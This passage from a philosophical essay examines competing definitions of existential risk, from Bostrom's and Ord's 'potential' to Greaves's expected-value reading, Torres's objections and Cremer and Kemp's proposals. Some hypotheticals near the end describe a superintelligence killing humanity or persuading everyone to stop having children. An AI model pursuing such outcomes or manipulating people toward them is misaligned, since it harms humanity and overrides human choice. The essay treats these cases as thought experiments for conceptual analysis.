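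It's less clear that the expected-value definition would make the field look scientific. Cremer and Kemp think it's too ambiguous for a rigorous risk assessment that other researchers could repeat, because it doesn't specify how much value has to be lost or how probable the loss has to be. They even think Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity has one advantage over an abstract word like "value", because readers can see the commitment and reject it. Greaves's refinements answer some of this, but they make the definition much harder to apply. A volcanologist can try to estimate the chance that an eruption stops agriculture for ten years, but nothing in volcanology helps to estimate what fraction of humanity's expected value this would destroy.

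Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have had some doubts. Greaves reports that both suggested to her in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. For example, it might suit scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of value. Greaves would keep the evaluative definition and use it to decide which events deserve separate, more factual study. Cremer and Kemp would divide the work more sharply, with scientists studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe, and philosophers studying how bad extinction would be and which futures are worth having.

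"Scientific and philosophical inquiry" looks like two contexts rather than one. The expected-value definition suits philosophers, who need to compare extinction with a dictatorship. Scientists would usually do better with a definition that names an outcome whose probability they can try to estimate. If the right definition depends on the context, Torres probably needed at least one more definition.

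### One term, two totals

The bigger problem is that scholars and the public hear each other's claims about existential risk, but would be using different definitions. Suppose a researcher thinks the next century carries a 3 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance of a collapse with almost no prospect of recovery, a 10 per cent chance of a collapse from which people would probably recover, and a 5 per cent chance of an almost inescapable dictatorship. Assume that only one of these can happen. Existential risk is then 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 per cent on the expected-value definition and 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 per cent on the public definition. The researcher could truthfully give either figure, but the two figures share only the 5 percentage points from the first two outcomes.

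This kind of confusion already happens. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that, without a clear definition of the outcome and a time horizon, a probability of extinction can look precise while obscuring large differences between assessments.

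Specialists can run into this problem too. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, then explains that he may use "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably because his review covers only scenarios related to extinction. This is roughly in line with pluralism. But when he discusses engineered diseases, he contrasts one judgement that full human extinction is extremely unlikely with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. As Convergence Analysis notes, Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes disasters with survivors. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from the definitions.

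Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested a simpler solution in 2015. They thought "existential risk" was jargon and advised people to say "extinction risk" whenever that would do. This partly anticipates Torres, who also proposes simpler language for a general audience. But Torres keeps the term "existential risk" and changes its meaning, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord switch to a different term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's approach is better for anything involving numbers. A scholar who wants to warn the public about extinction and collapse can just say "extinction and collapse", preferably adding whether the collapse would be permanent.

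## Does Ord's 2020 definition escape the objections?

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to Bostrom's word "potential" a year after Torres's *Inquiry* paper appeared online. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that destruction. The catastrophe could be extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia that people can't escape. Ord doesn't mention extinction in the definition because extinction would destroy all our potential anyway.

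Ord uses "humanity" broadly, to include any new kinds of moral agents, meaning beings that respond to moral reasons, that we might give rise to. He doesn't think only humans matter, but we are the only beings we know of that can work out what is best and choose to do it. Our potential therefore includes the good we could do for animals and for anyone else our actions affect.

The destruction can be partial. Ord includes a permanent collapse after which a few minor kinds of flourishing remain, and disasters that leave a remote chance of recovery, as long as "the greater part of our potential is gone". Beyond that, he leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis thought "destruction" could sound total, and suggested "destruction of the vast majority" of our potential instead. They would call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but add that this doesn't make them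 unimportant.

The catastrophe doesn't have to be sudden either. If climate change ruined our future, Ord would date the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects came much later.

Ord also deliberately doesn't say how the futures open to us determine our potential, and this omission causes most of the problems with his definition.

### Torres's 2015 objections

Ord's definition avoids several of Torres's earlier objections. It doesn't use the scope-and-severity grid, so Torres's complaint that the grid mixes space with time doesn't apply. A wiser species that evolved from ours would still count as "humanity", so its arrival wouldn't be a catastrophe.

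Ord's definition also avoids the chimpanzee objection. Even if the chimpanzees' descendants built a civilisation after the volcanic winter, humanity's potential would be gone, because we wouldn't have given rise to them. Ord's and Bostrom's definitions could give different results here, although Greaves calls them "essentially equivalent". Bostrom's is about intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include a chimpanzee civilisation.

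Ord also dropped the word "permanent", though Greaves points out that he still intends the loss to be permanent. His wording at least allows the weaker sense of permanence, so the 900-million-year dark age could count.

The hostile replacement is a harder case. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", a bad world that people want, include one that locks in a single fundamentalist religion. Torres's fanatical posthumans seem to have done that, so Ord could call their takeover an existential catastrophe however happy they are. But it would count as one because of their religion. If equally murderous posthumans were open-minded and used the future as well as we would have, they would be the "humanity" that fulfilled our potential, which is the kind of result Torres objected to in 2015.

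Torres returned to this problem in 2025. If "humanity" includes any descendants with our moral status, a superintelligence that qualified could kill every one of us without causing "human extinction". Torres says this would be "more like genocide than omnicide". Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is trying to replace it.

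The objection that "potential" is unclear also applies to Ord's definition. Torres's transhumanist and anarcho-primitivist could both accept it word for word and still disagree about what humanity's potential is. Ord would postpone this dispute until humanity has reduced existential risk to a low level, which he calls "existential security". Humanity would then hold a "Long Reflection" about what it wants to achieve.

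Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, think this gets the order wrong, because we can't tell whether we have reached existential security until we know what would count as losing our potential. They accept that some cases are easy. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out many kinds of good future. Ord could add that we can keep our options open without knowing which future is best, but he also wants to rule out dystopias, which means judging some futures now. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that his own judgements are neutral, since the book's last chapter dwells on transhumanist expansion into space. They find no explanation of why someone who values freedom or equality should regard a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe.

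Kritika Maheshwari raised a related problem in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book. If our potential is the whole set of futures open to us, it includes genocides and long ages of misery, and extinction would be bad partly because it would deprive us of those. Counting only the good futures could fix this, but it would bring back the value judgement that Ord wanted to postpone. Maheshwari also asks how anyone would know that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't done so already.

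### What could "potential" mean?

Greaves considers three ways to make the word "potential" precise. One, which Ord discusses in an endnote, is that our potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. If you skip a party where you would have met your soulmate, a future with that person may be closed to you forever. But Greaves doubts that any future closes completely. You might still meet the same person some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. If no future closes completely, the best future always remains possible, so under this definition nothing can destroy our potential.

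Ignoring absurdly unlikely futures doesn't solve the problem. Greaves's version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship leaves a "narrow escape hatch", about a 1 per cent chance that people overthrow the regime. That isn't absurdly unlikely, so on this reading the best future is still open and our potential hasn't fallen. Yet the takeover seems to be the kind of event that the definition should include. Ord can't accept this reading, because he counts disasters that leave a remote chance of recovery as existential catastrophes. One could set a minimum probability that excludes the escape, but once probabilities matter, it is more natural to weight each future by its probability. This leads to the second reading, on which our potential is the expected value of the future.

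On the third reading, also from Ord's endnote, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This may be closest to what people ordinarily mean by "potential". A gifted student who never works still has potential, and we say she is wasting it. But Greaves rejects this reading, since many existential catastrophes are catastrophes only because we don't expect people to act well. In the earlier example, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. But if everyone in the dictatorship acted as well as possible, the dictator would step down, so expected value given ideal behaviour stays close to 100.

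A defender of Ord's definition could assume ideal behaviour only from the regime's subjects. Their best efforts might raise the chance of escape from 1 to 3 per cent, so the takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe. But the definition would then have to specify whose behaviour is assumed to be ideal, and it's hard to see a general rule for that.

Greaves concludes that the best precise version of a definition based on potential is equivalent to one based on expected value. She thinks using expected value directly would be less confusing. If she's right, Ord's definition is much the same as the one Torres tentatively recommended to academics in 2019. It would also do part of what Torres wanted from pluralism, because "potential" could be the plain wording and "expected value" the technical wording of a single concept. Torres's own two definitions, by contrast, pick out different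 events.

Still, Greaves's conclusion is about what "potential" *should* mean. Someone who expects humanity to waste a great opportunity might say that our potential is high but the expected value of our future is low. That would be a contradiction on her reading.

### A good life for a billion years

Torres's criticism became much harsher in a 2020 paper, "Is existential risk a useless category?". One of its scenarios begins with a decade in which researchers cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, and find new ways to prevent large epidemics. Life expectancy rises to 95 around the world, and the population settles at about eight billion. Then technological progress stops for good. People live like this for a billion years, with more opportunities for self-actualisation than ever before, until the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

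Bostrom's definition counts this as permanent stagnation and therefore as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a war that kills everyone next year. Torres thought it shouldn't count. Cremer and Kemp give a similar example, in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They suspect many people would deny that this is morally equivalent to extinction.

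Ord's definition seems to have the same problem. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then something that "simply locks in the current state" would be an existential catastrophe. His example is irrevocably giving up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's prospects. The comparison is less convincing for Torres's plateau, because an uneducated child ends up worse off than other people, while the people on the plateau are better off than almost anyone who has ever lived.

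How much the plateau loses depends on what we compare it with. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 95 years, there will be about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives over a billion years. That is roughly eight times the cautious estimate Bostrom used to argue for putting existential risk first. But Torres also cites an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, and compared with that, the plateau loses almost all the potential lives. Whether it counts as a triumph or an existential catastrophe may therefore depend on how many digital people we could run on computers in other galaxies.

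Torres writes that, for a total utilitarian who cares about the long term, the difference in value between two of the paper's scenarios would be negligible. One reader replied in an online discussion that the difference might be negligible compared with the gap between either scenario and utopia, but still not small in absolute terms. One person's terrible suffering is a negligible part of all the suffering in the world over ten years, and someone can say so without being callous. This is a fair defence of the people who use the concept, but it doesn't explain why the plateau and extinction should share a name.

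Another reader objected that the paper attacked only Bostrom's conception of existential risk, although its title suggested a broader target. A third reader agreed with Torres about the plateau because they think an existential catastrophe must push welfare or moral values permanently far below today's level. They made an exception for permanently losing the ability to settle space, since this would make eventual extinction inevitable. Bostrom and Ord measure the loss from what could have been, whereas this reader mostly measures it from the present. This definition also has an odd result, because it wouldn't count a disaster that permanently returned our descendants from a far better life to today's standard of living.

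The paper also discusses a danger that Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, saw in Bostrom's arithmetic. Suppose the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, removing that chance is worth 10<sup>10</sup> lives, over a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who took this literally might destroy the whole country to stop one person. Häggström suggested that the attack would raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he ultimately decided that some acts are never permissible, however much future value is at stake. One of the online readers pointed out that people have justified similar trades, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, without appealing to astronomical numbers. Ord's definition doesn't require anyone to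 accept such trades. The danger comes from combining it with the view that a large enough benefit can justify anything.

Torres still objected in 2023, writing in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that people shouldn't care about existential risks "in the canonical sense", because the utopian vision behind the concept is a "nonstarter" and could be dangerous.

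### Losses too small to count

The plateau is a problem partly because both definitions need a line between catastrophes and lesser losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, questions how useful that line is and argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if almost every possible future is either extremely good or close to worthless. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously in value.

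Suppose that new bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make the future 5 per cent worse for ever. If a good future is worth 100, expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. The paper separates the two effects as follows:

change in expected value = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

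P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript b marks values without the action, and x marks values with it. In this case the change is (0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4, because lower existential risk adds 1 but the worse future subtracts 5.

On Ord's definition, the 5 per cent loss isn't an existential catastrophe because most of our potential remains. That's a reasonable way to use the word "catastrophe", but someone who worked only on reducing existential risk would then choose the world government, even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

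*Beyond Existential Risk* also describes a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Unlike in Torres's plateau, technology keeps advancing, but this future is similarly modest compared with one containing 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. Intuitively, it has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. One possible explanation is that value has a fairly low upper limit. If so, the plateau might be close to the limit too, and Ord could agree with Torres that it isn't a catastrophe.

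With such a limit, however, what we ought to do today could depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, because they might already have used up most of the available value. The paper treats this as absurd. Ord could avoid Torres's conclusion about the plateau, but only by taking a disputed position on value.

### Can people study the risks without the ethics?

Cremer and Kemp separate the science from the philosophy and divide each into two parts. In *extinction ethics*, philosophers would ask whether and why human extinction is bad. In *existential ethics*, they would compare different societies and futures to help decide what counts as an existential risk. Scientists would study *catastrophic risks* and *extinction risks* as separate subjects. A biologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without deciding whether Torres's plateau would be a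 tragedy.

They don't expect this to remove values from risk analysis altogether. To judge whether a precaution is proportionate, for example, people still need some view about what it protects. As an easier first step, Cremer and Kemp suggest identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, before trying to agree on what our potential is.

Greaves isn't convinced that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe would help. The only one available is premature extinction. One could add descriptions of permanent dictatorships and unrecovered collapses, but whoever wrote the list would rely on their own beliefs about which events are bad enough and likely enough to include. Someone with different beliefs might think the list omitted the most important events. Greaves sees a trade-off, because a more descriptive definition is more informative but applies to fewer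 cases.

These positions conflict less than they seem. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to be able to study extinction without a theory of potential, and Greaves agrees that extinction is a useful concept in its own right. But somebody still has to decide how to divide effort between preventing extinction and preventing a permanent dictatorship. That requires judging how bad each would be, which a definition like Ord's is at least meant to help with.

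### Is losing our potential bad?

In a 2025 article, Torres asks whether it would be bad if an artificial superintelligence caused our extinction. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths, but people disagree about whether anything else matters.

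On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. On *further-loss views*, Being Extinct can also be bad because it prevents such things as future happiness, art or scientific discovery. On *pro-extinctionist views*, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because it would end human suffering or the damage we do to nature. Most pro-extinctionists nevertheless oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

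Of the three, only further-loss views treat lost potential as a reason to regret extinction. Torres accepts an equivalence view "with some qualifications" and has some sympathy for further-loss views and for the arguments behind pro-extinctionism, but is not a pro-extinctionist. This disagreement about lost potential is more fundamental than the 2015 objections, because no rewording of "potential" would persuade someone who doesn't think losing it is bad in itself.

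In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence uses good philosophical arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Ord's definition makes this an existential catastrophe unless the machine itself counts as "humanity", while on an equivalence view nothing bad has happened. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have agreed with Ord that the outcome was terrible, since he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

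The expected-value definition doesn't suit equivalence theorists much better. Some of them may agree with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies, and for them Greaves's benchmark, immediate and painless extinction, would involve no loss of value. A large fraction of zero is zero, so any event that made the future even slightly worse would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who don't think premature extinction is very bad would need a different benchmark. She expects them to want the concept anyway, for cases such as a permanent dictatorship. An equivalence theorist could fear such a dictatorship because the people living under it would suffer.
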